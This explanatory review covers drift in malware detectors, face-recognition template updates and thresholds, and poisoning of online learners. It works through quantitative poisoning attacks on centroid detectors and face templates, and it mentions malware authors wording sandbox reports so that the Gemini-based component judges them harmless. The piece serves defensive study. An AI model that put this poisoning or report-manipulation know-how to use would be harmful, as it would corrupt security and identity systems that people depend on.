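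The size of the loss depends heavily on the data and the details of training. In *ADAPT*, Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) trained a similar kind of model on Android apps from 2019 and tested it on apps from July 2020 to December 2021. It missed 65.6% of the malware. On Windows files from the collection that Saul and colleagues used, the same kind of model missed only 1.2%, although the test period, April to September 2020, included the months in which Saul and colleagues' trees did worst. Alam and colleagues trained on more recent files, from October to December 2019, and their model flagged 0.30% of harmless files, against 0.10% for Saul and colleagues' trees. Both differences may have helped it catch more malware. A vendor therefore can't apply one retraining interval from the literature to every detector.

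A random train-test split hides this loss. Researchers shuffle all their files, train the model on perhaps 80% of them and test it on the rest. The model can then learn from December's malware before they test it on June's, whereas a deployed detector can't learn from future samples. Shuffling also puts near-identical files on both sides of the split. If a malicious app in the test set has one close relative from the same day, there is about an 80% chance that the model trained on that relative, which makes the app much easier to detect.

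Ghiani and colleagues' results suggest how much a random split overstates a detector's performance. At each point between 2014 and 2018, they trained a model on all the Android apps collected so far. It averaged an F1 score of 93.9 on held-out apps from periods it had already trained on, and 75.8 on apps from the current period and later ones. The first figure resembles what a random split measures, and the second is closer to what a customer would experience.

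### Full retraining and online updating

The simplest remedy is to retrain the detector on all the old and new samples. In Ghiani and colleagues' tests, this usually worked better than updates that use fewer resources, but they consider it impractical for antivirus companies, whose collections can reach billions of examples. A company also has to keep all the old files or their features, and someone has to label the new ones.

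Online learning avoids repeated training. Narayanan and colleagues' detector, DroidOL, adjusted its weights after each app and could then discard the app. They ran it on 87,257 apps from 2014 in date order, and it classified 84.29% of them correctly. It beat a standard model retrained every day by more than four percentage points, and models trained only once by much more.

The comparison favored online learning in two ways. The test computer's 32 GB of memory limited the retrained models to the last ten days of apps, while DroidOL kept what it had learned from every earlier app. This helped because more than 40% of the malware in the older collection had a relative created over a year before or after it. DroidOL also received each app's true label right after its prediction, whereas a vendor would have to wait for that label or act on a provisional one. An accuracy of 84% on a collection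 that was about half malware is far too low for a real network, where most files are harmless.

### Asking analysts about the hardest files

Active learning reduces the labelling work by sending analysts only the files the model is least sure about. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) built a well-known version in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*. Their neural network places similar apps close together, as a facial recognition system does with faces. It predicts a label for each new app, and a separate calculation scores how uncertain that prediction is, using the prediction itself and the known labels of the training apps. An analyst then labels the most uncertain apps as malicious or harmless and names the family of any malware. *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) explains that each month the new labels join the training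 set, training resumes from the existing model, and the model is tested on the next month's apps.

Alam and colleagues tested detectors with only 50 labels a month, when an average test month in their 2020–2021 collection had about 1,160 apps. Decision trees reached an F1 score of 62.5 when retrained with 50 randomly chosen labels, and 81.3 when retrained with labels for the 50 apps whose classification was most uncertain. Chen, Ding and Wagner's neural network reached 68.5, so the choice of apps seems to have mattered more here than the more complicated model. These scores aren't comparable with Alam and colleagues' main results, which come from a separate experiment where similar trees scored only 68.3 even with a true label for every app.

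Labeling fifty apps a month takes little analyst time, but the method misses the malware that developers have disguised most successfully. Alam and colleagues used a simple rule that sends an app to an analyst only if the model classifies it with low confidence. Malware that the model classifies as harmless with high confidence therefore does not reach an analyst.

### Letting the model label its own data

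Pseudo-labelling uses no new human labels. The model labels new files itself and trains on the labels it is confident about as if they were true. This risks self-poisoning, in which a model learns from its own mistake and becomes more confident in it. Adaptive Random Forest, an older method that Alam and colleagues tested, ended up flagging 91.8% of harmless files in one Windows collection, even though no attacker was involved.

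ADAPT, Alam and colleagues' own method, tries to prevent this. Each month it goes through these steps:

1. The current model scores the new files. ADAPT keeps a "harmless" label only if the model is very confident, but accepts a "malicious" label with less confidence. For one model the starting thresholds were 0.97 and 0.70.
2. It makes altered copies of the training files by swapping some of their features with those of other files in the same class. It keeps a copy only if the model still gives it the original label.
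3. It blends pairs of files and their labels, which makes the model less overconfident.
4. It retrains the model on the original labelled data, the newly labelled files and the artificial examples.

The thresholds in the first step also move with the data:

new threshold = λ · (this month's average confidence for that class) + (1 − λ) · (starting threshold)

If λ were 0.5 and the model's average confidence in its malware verdicts were 0.60, the malware threshold would fall from 0.70 to 0.65. The idea is that malware changes faster than harmless software, so a strict threshold would exclude the new malware that is most useful for training. Developers of harmless apps have little reason to disguise them as malware.

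The table gives the share of malware that decision trees missed in each collection. The last column shows the same kind of model retrained with true labels but without ADAPT's artificial examples.

| Test files | Never retrained | ADAPT | Retrained with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, 2020–2021 | 65.6% | 56.6% | 41.2% |
| Android apps, 2013–2018 | 42.7% | 22.2% | 17.6% |
| Windows files, 2018 | 11.4% | 8.7% | 10.1% |
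| PDF files, 2012 | 3.2% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Windows files, 2020 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

ADAPT helped in every row, but in the hardest collection it still missed more than half of the malware. A model retrained with true labels still missed 41% there, so stale training data was only part of the problem. ADAPT can also raise more false alarms. For the 2013–2018 apps, the share of harmless apps that the model flagged rose from 0.97% to 2.26%, because the lower malware threshold caused more harmless apps to be mislabelled as malware. These labelling errors were worst after about four years without human labels.

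This makes pseudo-labelling more plausible as a way to cover the weeks before reliable labels arrive than as a replacement for them. It also gives outsiders a direct way to influence training, since anyone who can make the model classify a file confidently has in effect chosen its label. Alam and colleagues leave deliberate poisoning to future work.

### Retraining only when the data change

A vendor can also save effort by retraining only when new files start to look different. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) sorted 23,190 malicious Android apps by date and divided them into batches of 50. Their drift detector learns what a typical app in one batch looks like and counts how many apps in the next batch fall outside that pattern. If the ratio of unusual to typical apps changes by more than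 a set amount, the system retrains the model. This check needs no labels, although the retraining does.

The neural network averaged 82.5% accuracy without retraining and 96.7% with retraining on every batch. With the drift detector, it reached 94.9% and was retrained about 65% less often.

That is a good result, but the task was easier than malware detection because the data included no harmless apps and the models only had to distinguish one malware family from another. Berruz Chungata and colleagues also had too few apps to set some aside for tuning, so they tuned each model on the same apps they tested it on, and they describe the results as an upper bound. The experiment supports the idea that a vendor can skip many retraining rounds, but it gives little guidance on how many a real detector could skip.

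### Updates that undo earlier detections

Continual learning updates a model mainly on new data while trying to preserve what it learned before. A neural network updated only on this month's files can lose its ability to recognise last year's, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One way to reduce it is to keep a small store of old examples and mix them into each update. Another is to penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier data.

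Ghiani and colleagues point out that a model can improve on average and still get worse for particular files. They call it a security regression when an update makes the model miss malware that the previous version caught. The relationship is simple:

loss of accuracy = share of files newly wrong − share of files newly right

A drop in accuracy doesn't show how many old threats an update has let back in. Suppose a detector is tested on ten malware files before and after an update. One update makes it miss one file it used to catch, with no new detections. Another makes it miss three files it used to catch but detect two it used to miss. Accuracy falls by ten percentage points in both cases, but the second update lets three times as many old threats back in. These files can still be dangerous because malware developers often reuse or lightly modify old malware, and a signature may not catch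 the modified versions.

In tests on Android apps from 2014 to 2019, ordinary continual learning methods typically caused regressions in about 3% of malware per update, and in about 6% with a simpler type of model. To reduce this, Ghiani and colleagues added a penalty to the training. For each file it is:

penalty = (α + β if the old model was right) × ½ · (distance between the old and new outputs)²

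With α set to 1 and β to 0.5, the penalty for changing the output for a file is one and a half times as large if the old model had it right. With one continual learning method, regressions fell from 3.4% to 1.2% on the apps from 2017 to 2019. On the apps from 2014 to 2018, they fell from 2.9% to 1.8%, but the share of malware the model caught also fell, from 85% to 81%.

### Trident: fewer updates with behavioural rules

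Saul and colleagues tried to reduce the need for retraining. Their system, Trident, relies partly on behaviour, which changes more slowly than a file's static features. A new piece of malware may have unfamiliar code but still hide its files or restart itself in the same way as older malware.

Saul and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, sandbox reports on 4,307 malicious files from the first month of their data. For each file, Gemini picked out suspicious behaviours and wrote a rule to detect each one, producing 13,998 rules. They ran the rules on 7,006 harmless files and threw out any that flagged even one. They also removed rules that didn't work properly, which left 8,648, and grouped those that described the same behaviour.

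The check on harmless files was essential because Gemini alone flagged too many of them. When asked to judge 1,000 reports directly, it caught 96.2% of the malware but wrongly flagged 8.8% of the harmless files. In one case it flagged a signed, legitimate program partly because the program changed the computer's internet proxy settings. A detection rule based on that behaviour flagged 158 of the harmless files, so it had to be dropped.

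Trident takes a majority vote between the rules, Gemini's own verdict and a conventional set of decision trees that uses static features. It asks Gemini about a new file only when the rules and the trees disagree. The trees help with malware that stays quiet or crashes in the sandbox, since the rules have little to work with there. Averaged over the test months, the results were:

| Detector | Malware caught | Harmless files flagged |
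|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, never retrained | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Decision trees, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Rules and Gemini, without the trees | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| Trident, never retrained | 96.4% | 0.03% |

If 1,000 of an office's million files were malicious, Trident's rates would give about 964 correct alarms and 300 false ones. The trees retrained monthly would give 958 correct alarms and about 800 false ones. Trident's F1 score was about the same at the end of the year as at the start. Each month, the retraining of the trees added true labels for only a random 1% of the previous month's files, so a vendor with more labels might get better results from it.

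A more serious problem is that the test files date from 2019 and 2020, while Gemini's training data run to January 2025 and may include these files or descriptions of them. Even if Gemini hadn't memorised any, it could draw on information about techniques that became common after the first month, an advantage no language model available in 2019 could have offered.

Saul and colleagues tested whether Gemini can write useful rules for malware it has never seen, using malware first seen in 2026. They generated new rules from 4,307 samples and tested them on 589 others. The rules caught 93.9%, almost the same as before. This is good evidence that Gemini can do so, but much weaker evidence that the rules would last a year, because the test did not follow them over time. The test also used no new harmless files, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms the rules would raise on current software.

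Trident relies on Google for some of its upkeep, because Gemini's verdict decides disputed cases and Google can change or withdraw the model. During the 2026 check, Saul and colleagues lost access to the version they had been using and had to switch to Gemini 3.1. The reports given to Gemini can also include file names and commands chosen by the malware's developer, who could try to word them so that the program looks harmless.

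## What changes in a facial recognition system after deployment

A government's facial recognition system usually changes less than its malware detector. The supplier trains the neural network before selling it, and the customer runs it without further training until the next upgrade. In the meantime, the customer enrols new people, adds photographs of people already enrolled and sometimes changes the match threshold. Any of these changes can affect who gets through a gate or whose name an officer sees.

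NIST, the US standards institute, tested 203 algorithms for its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), which describes installed software as "fixed and constant until upgraded." Suppliers rarely train the software on a customer's own images because, according to NIST, customers can't simply switch training on.

### The network, the template and the threshold

The developer trains the network on a large collection of labelled faces, adjusting its weights until pictures of the same person produce similar embeddings. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) point out in *Biometric Backdoors* that the trained network also works on faces outside the training data.

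The customer, by contrast, controls the threshold. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), a NIST scientist who tests these systems, says the system's owner sets the threshold to carry out a policy.

One-to-one verification compares the new picture with the template of one claimed identity, as at a passport gate. One-to-many search compares it with the whole gallery. NIST distinguishes three kinds of search:

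| Purpose of the search | Example | Threshold | When a person reviews the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that somebody is enrolled | Boarding a cruise ship | High | Rarely, usually when there is no match |
| Check that somebody is not enrolled | Looking for people who were deported | High | Rarely, when there is a match |
| Find out who somebody is | A crime scene photograph | Zero | Always |

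With a threshold of zero, the software always returns the closest faces in the gallery, even if the person is not enrolled. In that case, the reviewer has to reject all of them.

### Why a larger gallery produces more wrong matches

As the gallery grows, a search becomes more likely to return a wrong match, whereas a verification always makes just one comparison. If *f* is the chance that two strangers' pictures pass the threshold, and *N* is the number of records, then:

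chance of at least one wrong match = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

Figures in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) show how small *f* has to be. The test ran 331,201 searches for people who were not in a gallery of 12 million, which amounts to nearly 4 trillion comparisons. At a threshold where one search in 400 returned a wrong match, there would be about 828 wrong matches, so *f* would be about 1 in 5 billion. The table applies the same *f* to galleries of other sizes.

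| Gallery | Chance that a search for a stranger returns a wrong match |
|---|---|
| 300 passengers on one flight | About 1 in 16 million |
| 12 million records | 1 in 400 |
| 1.2 billion records | About 22% |

The last row uses the size of the databases behind ICE's phone app, Mobile Fortify, as reported in Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). It illustrates the effect of size but does not estimate the app's error rate, because the databases may hold several images of one person, a scan may not search all of them, and a street photograph is usually worse than a mugshot. The formula also assumes that the errors are independent and that the software compares the face with each record separately, which some algorithms don't do.

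To bring the largest gallery back to one wrong match in 400 searches, the operator would need a threshold that only about one in 480 billion pairs of strangers would pass. More people who are in the gallery would then fail to match. Some algorithms adjust the scores automatically as the gallery grows, so the operator doesn't have to make this decision. The same two photographs can then score differently after a few million more people have enrolled, even though nobody has changed the network or the threshold.

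### Adding new pictures to a template

Template update is the closest that facial recognition usually comes to learning on the job. In its simplest form, the rule has two steps:

1. Accept the new sample if its distance from the stored template is below the update threshold.
2. Add the sample to the template.

The threshold for updating the template can be stricter than the threshold for logging in. Lovisotto and colleagues found that current systems generally used the same threshold for both, so that the template could keep up with changes in the user's appearance. A stricter update threshold would admit fewer impostors' pictures, but it would also reject pictures of the user with a new beard, which are the most useful for keeping the template current.

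How far an update extends a template depends on whether the system compares new faces with the nearest stored picture or with the average of the stored pictures. Suppose that faces lie along a line, the enrolled picture is at 0, and a face must be within a distance of 1 to pass. A face at 1.5 fails. The owner then logs in with a picture at 0.8, and the system stores it. If the system uses the nearest stored picture, the face at 1.5 is now 0.7 away and passes. If it uses the average, which has moved to 0.4, the face is still 1.1 away and fails. The wider reach helps the owner if the face at 1.5 is their own a few months later, but the face could also belong to the owner's brother, who would then be let in.

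Apple's Face ID updates its face templates without supervision. As Lovisotto and colleagues described it in 2019, the phone adds a new sample after a successful login if the picture is good enough. It can also update the template when a face fails to match and the person promptly enters the right passcode. Microsoft's Windows Hello required a PIN or password before any update.

A passcode is a separate check on identity, but it shows only that the person knows the passcode. If the owner's sister knows it and types it after the phone has rejected her face, the phone could treat her picture as a new picture of the owner. Apple puts the chance of a random stranger unlocking the phone with their face at about one in a million, but warns that it is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

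### How ageing raises missed matches

Grother and colleagues enrolled the earliest photograph of each of 3.1 million adults, then searched for them with 10.3 million photographs taken up to 18 years later. The miss rate rose steadily with the number of years between the photographs. For every algorithm, ageing over that period raised the miss rate much more than enlarging the database of enrolled people to 12 million did.

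The algorithm also mattered a great deal. The more accurate ones made fewer errors after 18 years than middling ones made after four. An older study, *Face Recognition Performance* (2017), followed 18,007 people over an average of 8.5 years and fitted statistical models to the scores from two commercial products. It estimated that, with the threshold set to accept one stranger in 10,000, one product could still verify 99% of people after 8.5 years and the other after 10.5 years. Accuracy fell significantly after that.

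Newer networks have extended these limits but not removed them. Grother enrolled his own 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. The algorithms matched it to a 2021 photo and to a full-profile photo from 2014. The test covered only one person, and Grother still lists long-term ageing among the remaining causes of error, along with very poor images, injuries and children's faces.

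This evidence supports taking new photographs more strongly than it supports letting a government system choose them by itself. Grother and colleagues regard scheduled retakes, such as those at passport renewal, as the only way to limit the effects of ageing. A phone photographs its owner many times a day, so each new picture differs only slightly from the last, but a border camera may not photograph a traveller for ten years. By then, an automatic rule might reject the picture needed to update the record.

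It isn't clear that a template needs many pictures. In its 2019 tests, NIST found slightly fewer misses when the gallery held all of a person's mugshots than when it held only the latest. But after NIST removed images that should not have been in the test, such as profile views and faces printed on T-shirts, the galleries with one recent picture per person did better.

### How CBP's galleries grow

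CBP makes a new gallery for each flight or voyage, but the collection of photographs it draws from keeps growing. That collection includes passport and visa photographs and pictures from earlier border inspections. DHS's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry* (2025), the rule behind the system, also lists pictures from other encounters with the US government. A noncitizen's photograph from one arrival can therefore become the reference picture for a later trip. Pictures of US citizens don't build up in the same way, because CBP soon deletes them.

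Land crossings work differently because CBP receives no passenger list for people on foot or in private cars. For pedestrians, it makes a one-to-one comparison between the live picture and the travel document where possible. The rule also allows CBP to build a local gallery of noncitizens who often use a particular crossing, from photographs taken there. Every reference picture in such a gallery would come from CBP's own earlier encounters. A passport photograph comes from a separate application, so it gives a more independent check of identity.

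The rule also lengthens the time over which CBP has to recognise a face. DHS wants to photograph travellers of all ages partly so that it can link a child's immigration records to that person's adult records. Grother's list of remaining problems includes both children and long gaps between pictures. DHS cites internal CBP studies of match accuracy to support ending the age exemptions.

### Moving the threshold

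In Grother and colleagues' tests with 12 million people, the two most accurate algorithms would miss between 3% and 5% of enrolled people if the owner set the threshold to allow only one wrong match in every 1,000 searches for people who were not enrolled. All the others in the comparison, which included only strong performers, would miss more than 8%. If there were no threshold and human reviewers looked through the 50 closest faces instead, the best algorithms in NIST's 2019 tests would miss about 0.1%.

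The effects also differ between groups. Grother gives results for one algorithm that compared pictures of men aged 20 to 35 at a single worldwide threshold. The nominal false match rate was 3 in 100,000, or about 1 in 33,000. Among men from the same part of the world, the actual rate ranged from about 1 in 24,000 in one region to 1 in 1,550 in another. An operator who lowers the threshold to shorten a queue could therefore cause many more false matches in some groups than expected from the average rate.

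### Replacing the network

The biggest change to most systems is a new neural network. NIST found in 2019 that error rates had fallen to about a hundredth of their 2010 level, mainly because developers had replaced their old methods with deep neural networks. It advised customers to ask suppliers for the latest version, and noted that police could repeat searches that had once found nothing.

Facial recognition algorithms have continued to improve. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a large supplier, reports that its newest algorithm made over 40% fewer identification errors in NIST's visa and border test than the version it submitted in 2025. This figure comes from the company's own summary, and the gain may be smaller at a particular airport than on NIST's images. Still, a customer who keeps an old network for several years gives up a good deal of accuracy. Grother calls the use of old algorithms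 a risk and recommends contracts that make replacement easy.

When the customer changes networks, it can't keep using the old templates, because each network produces its own kind of embedding. The templates in NIST's tests ranged from under 100 bytes to over four kilobytes, and NIST saw no prospect of a standard format. The customer has to run every stored photograph through the new network, so it must have kept the photographs as well as the templates.

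An agency that upgrades its software also has to choose a new threshold, because scores from different products aren't comparable. Grother used old and new software to compare two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm gave a score of 0.4118, which was a strong match because fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would score that high. A 2014 algorithm gave a higher score, 0.562, but this was a failed match because one in 500 pairs of strangers would score that high. If an agency kept its old threshold after an upgrade, it could let in nearly everyone or nobody.

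### Using operational images to adjust the software

An agency can use images from its daily work to measure the software's error rate, choose a new threshold or retrain the network. Only retraining changes the network, but a supplier might describe all three as tuning. Grother and colleagues report that developers very often have no access to customers' images, with a possible exception when customers upload them to a cloud service that the developer runs.

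Biometric Update, a trade publication, suspects that CBP adjusts its systems using images from real encounters, which it inferred from DHS's inventory of AI uses. DHS's own entry for Mobile Fortify does not describe any use of agents' scans to adjust the software, but it leaves the details of the models to CBP's separate entry, so it neither confirms nor rules out the practice.

The border rule gives this inference slight support. DHS mentions in the rule CBP's efforts to run regular "statistical tests to bolster performance thresholds" and reduce possible bias. That could mean that CBP adjusts the match threshold based on the results, or only that it checks whether the system meets its targets. Neither would involve retraining. The rule also says that airlines, airports and their vendors may not keep travellers' photographs for their own business purposes and must delete them after sending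 them to CBP. This makes it harder for those companies to build a training set, but it doesn't restrict what CBP does with the images.

The inventory has also become a weaker check on such claims. DHS later revised it, and FedScoop found that CBP had lowered the risk status of the "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity" entry without giving a reason. CBP also erased the answers it had given about managing the system's risks.

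DHS documents that photographs from earlier encounters can enter CBP's later galleries, so the stored pictures update as the system is used. It does not document a CBP network that retrains itself, and public accounts of the FBI, EU and British police systems don't describe one either. None of these accounts describes a template that grows by the phone's rule, in which a match alone is enough to add a picture.

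### Wrong records that confirm themselves

A growing store of photographs can accumulate errors without any attacker. Suppose a clerk files Beth's photograph under Ana's name. When Beth next appears on camera, the software compares her with her own picture and reports a strong match with Ana. If the system saves the new photograph in Ana's record, that record now holds two pictures of Beth, and Beth's next match as Ana may be even stronger. Ana can still match too, because her original photograph is still in the record.

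The network's match is correct in this example, since the matching pictures show the same woman. A better network would only make the result look more certain. The high score shows that the faces match, but not that the first picture has the right name attached.

Mistakes of this kind occur in real collections. NIST found that some of the misses that remained in its 2019 tests came from clerical errors in the identity labels. One NEC algorithm appeared to miss 0.31% of people in a gallery with one recent picture each. The figure fell to 0.13% after NIST removed the label errors it knew of, along with profile views and images that did not show a face, so more than half of the apparent misses came from unsuitable or mislabelled images.

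The opposite mistake is to enrol one person under two names. Grother gives this as one reason why photos labelled as different people sometimes get very high similarity scores. A search then returns the right face under both names, and the software can't determine which is correct. Sometimes both records are genuine, since a person with two nationalities may have travelled on two passports. The duplicate profiles that airlines complain about in the EU's system could cause the same problem.

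Ordinary checks are poorly suited to finding a self-confirming error. CBP checks manually when a match fails, but in the example Beth does match, so nothing prompts anyone to look further. At an airport, the officer also starts from the name the software supplies. Someone would probably find the error only by comparing that name with Beth's passport or fingerprints.

### Two names for one woman

The best-known failure of Mobile Fortify happened during an immigration raid in Oregon in 2025. In testimony reported in 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*, a CBP official said the app returned two different names for a woman the agents had detained. Both names were wrong. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1353* attributes the names to separate scans and dates the incident to approximately mid-October.

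ICE had told members of Congress that the app gives a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status and that agents should trust it over a birth certificate. The Oregon case is strong evidence against that claim, because the app gave two different names for the same person and both were wrong. DHS's inventory also describes the results more cautiously, only as "possible matches". ICE had not finished setting up an appeal process for people affected by the app when DHS published the inventory.

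One case can't show how often the app is wrong, or that the software changed or learned anything between the scans. A fixed network can easily return different people for two different photographs. The Biggish's *DHS facial recognition app scans citizens without consent, lacks identity verification capability*, a second-hand summary, adds that the agent repositioned the woman's head between pictures and didn't know which result was correct. If so, the angle may have contributed to the different results. Grother says face recognition should work within about five degrees of turn to either side, and shows that both missed matches and false matches become more common as the head turns further.

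The woman may instead have been missing from the app's databases, in which case a system with a very low threshold would still have returned the nearest faces. The databases are also large enough to contain many people who look like her, and some of their records may carry the wrong name. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need the two photographs, the scores, the threshold and a list of the records the app searched.

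The Biggish reports that DHS keeps the app's data for 15 years. If an agent had accepted one of the names and the system had stored the woman's picture under it as a reference, later scans of her face could have returned the same name with a higher score. The reports do not say that this happened.

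## How far hostile data can move a learning system

If a learner is simple enough, we can calculate how many submissions an attacker needs to corrupt it. Kloft and Laskov (2010) did this for a detector of unusual network traffic in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. The same calculation applies to a face template that averages a person's pictures.

Their detector turns each item, such as a request to a web server, into a point in space. It stores the centre, which is the average of the points it has learned from. It accepts any new item within a distance *r* of the centre and flags everything else. Each accepted item becomes training data and moves the centre slightly.

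The attacker wants the detector to accept an exploit that lies outside the boundary. They can't edit the stored data, but they can send other items for the detector to learn from. If the exploit is three radii from the centre, the attacker has to move the centre two radii towards it. Kloft and Laskov write this displacement, measured in radii, as *D*.

### If the detector keeps everything

Suppose the detector has learned from *n* genuine points and never discards old points. The attacker then adds *i* points, with no genuine data arriving in between.

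1. The first new point joins *n* others, so its weight in the average is 1/(*n* + 1). The centre moves towards it by that fraction of the distance between them.
2. The detector rejects anything more than *r* away, so the centre can move at most 1/(*n* + 1) radii. The attacker achieves this by placing the point exactly on the boundary, in the direction of the exploit.
3. The second point joins *n* + 1 others and moves the centre by 1/(*n* + 2) radii, the third by 1/(*n* + 3), and so on.

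Adding up the moves gives:

*D* = 1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*), which is slightly less than ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

Solving for *i* gives the number of points the attacker needs:

*i* ≈ *n*(e^*D* − 1)

With *n* = 1,000 and *D* = 2, the formula gives 1,000 × (7.389 − 1), or about 6,389 points. The exact sum gives 6,393. (One line of Kloft and Laskov's proof gives the first new point a weight of 1/*n* instead of 1/(*n* + 1), but their final formula is right.) The attacker can't use fewer points by choosing a different sequence, because the size of each move depends only on how many points the detector already holds.

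The cost rises steeply with distance. Moving the centre a third radius would bring the total to about 19,100 points.

### If new points always have the same weight

A detector that keeps everything learns more and more slowly, so Kloft and Laskov also studied detectors that hold *n* fixed. In the simplest version, each new point has weight 1/*n* however long the detector has been running. Each boundary point then moves the centre by 1/*n* radii, and the total is:

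*D* = *i*/*n*, so *i* = *nD*

The same attack now takes 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 points. Deleting a random old point for each new one gives the same result on average, and Kloft and Laskov think that deleting the oldest point is no safer.

A rule that deletes the stored point most similar to the new one seemed more promising, since it should preserve variety in the data. In simulations with 100 stored points and 500 attack points, the centre still moved at a steady rate. The attack went faster when each item had more features, and with many features this rule was even less secure than the simplest version.

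### Why forgetting helps both the operator and the attacker

A detector forgets old data to keep up with genuine change. Suppose genuine traffic shifts by an amount small enough that the detector still accepts it. The table compares how long the detector's centre takes to cover 90% of that shift with how long an attacker needs to move the centre two radii.

| Detector that starts with 1,000 points | Genuine points needed to follow the shift | Attack points needed to move two radii |
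|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 9,000 | 6,389 |
| Gives each new point a weight of 1/1,000 | About 2,300 | 2,000 |

Forgetting old points speeds up both adaptation and poisoning, because the update rule treats every accepted point the same way, whoever sent it. The gap between a detector that forgets and one that keeps everything also widens with time. After a million points, the detector that keeps everything would need nine million more to follow the shift, and an attacker would need about 6.4 million to poison it. By then it is hard to poison mainly because it has almost stopped learning. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large fixed *n* as a compromise, which slows the attack and the adaptation by the same factor.

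Biggio, Fumera and colleagues applied both formulas to face templates in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, using the template-update threshold as the radius. A face template stores far fewer examples than a traffic detector. If a template averages ten pictures, an attacker needs 20 submissions to move it two radii with fixed weights, or about 64 if the template keeps every picture.

Running a fast learner and a slow one side by side can soften the trade-off. In *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González tested this on images of handwritten digits. Their system relied mainly on the fast learner until poisoned data arrived, then shifted most of the weight to the slow one. It set the weights by testing both learners on 200 images known to be clean, so it still depended on some data that the attacker couldn't alter.

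### When genuine data pull the centre back

The analysis so far has assumed that the attacker supplies all the new data. In practice, genuine items also arrive and pull the centre back towards its original position.

Suppose the attacker supplies a share *v* of the data, and each new point has weight 1/*n*. An attack point moves the centre forward by 1/*n* radii. A genuine point lies, on average, at the original centre, so it pulls the current centre back by *D*/*n* radii. The average change per update is therefore:

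[*v* − (1 − *v*)*D*] / *n*

The forward and backward pulls balance when *D* = *v*/(1 − *v*), and the centre stops there on average, however long the attack continues.

| Attacker's share of the data | Where the centre settles |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 radii |
| 5% | 0.05 radii |
| 10% | 0.11 radii |
| 20% | 0.25 radii |
| 50% | 1 radius |

With *n* = 1,000 and an attacker who supplies 5% of the updates, the centre moves 90% of this distance in about 2,420 updates, of which about 120 come from the attacker. After that, attack points mostly hold the centre in place.

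This is a much stronger protection than keeping all the old data, because an attacker can't overcome it by persistence alone. But it assumes that the average of the genuine data stays still, and online learning is used because that average moves. If genuine traffic drifts towards the exploit, the attacker has less work to do. The result is also an average, so when *n* is small the centre can move past it by chance.

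The derivation also assumes that the detector accepts every genuine point even after the centre has moved. In reality, some genuine points on the side the centre moved away from would fall outside the boundary. The detector would stop learning from them, so they would no longer pull the centre back. If it rejected half of the genuine data, an attacker with 5% of the incoming data would supply almost 10% of what the detector learned from.

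Kloft and Laskov drop this assumption in a second version of the model. The operator watches the false alarm rate, and if it rises above a limit α, restores a safe earlier version and switches off learning for a while. The average displacement then can't exceed:

[*v* + α(1 − *v*)] / [(1 − *v*)(1 − α)]

With a 5% share and a limit of 0.5%, this is about 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 in the simpler model. To use this protection, the operator needs a reliable estimate of the false alarm rate. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, and estimating the rate before the detector learns from it.

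The limit *v*/(1 − *v*) depends on the attacker's share, *v*, of the data behind one particular average. A person who sends a few thousand requests to a busy website supplies a tiny fraction of its traffic. But an impostor who stands in front of a camera claiming to be a colleague on holiday supplies all of the new data for that colleague's template, so the limit gives no protection.

### How small a shift can matter

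A shift of 0.05 radii is almost enough to make the model accept some exploits. Kloft and Laskov tested their model on 2,950 ordinary web requests and exploits of 20 types, which they had made to resemble ordinary requests in everything but the malicious content. The exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary, so by the formula an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the data, depending on the exploit.

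In a simulated attack using one exploit against a Microsoft web server, the formula predicted that the attacker would need to supply 15.2% of the data. The attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. This is good evidence that the formula works for this type of detector, at least on traffic from a single organisation.

Kloft and Laskov argue that supplying 5% or more of a popular site's traffic would cost too much for criminals who want to make money. This argument is weaker for a small site, and it doesn't apply directly to malware detection, because attackers may be able to produce thousands of slightly different files cheaply.

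### Mistakes that an attacker can force on a signature learner

Kloft and Laskov study how far an attacker can move a model. *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) gives lower bounds on the number of mistakes an attacker can force on software that writes signatures automatically. No learner of the kind covered can guarantee fewer mistakes than these bounds.

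A signature here is a set of byte patterns, and an item is malicious only if it contains all of them. The attacker surrounds each real pattern with decoys that look equally plausible to the learner. If there are *k* real patterns, each hidden in a group of *m* candidates, the learner has to find the right signature among *m*^*k* possibilities.

To see how the attacker forces a mistake, imagine an item that contains half of the candidates for the first pattern and all of the candidates for the others. It is malicious if the real first pattern is in the included half. The learner can't tell, so in the worst case it gets the answer wrong, and the correct label rules out only half of the candidates. The attacker can repeat this log₂ *m* times for each pattern:

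mistakes ≥ *k* · log₂ *m*

With five patterns and 1,024 candidates for each, the limit is 50 mistakes. Winnow, a learning algorithm from the 1980s, comes fairly close to this limit. A learner that makes random choices can at best halve the limit, to 25 mistakes on average.

The bounds get much worse if the learner must avoid one kind of error completely:

| Requirement on the learner | Mistakes an attacker can force |
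|---|---|
| None | 50 of either kind |
| No false alarms | 5,115 missed malicious items |
| No missed malicious items | More than a quadrillion false alarms |

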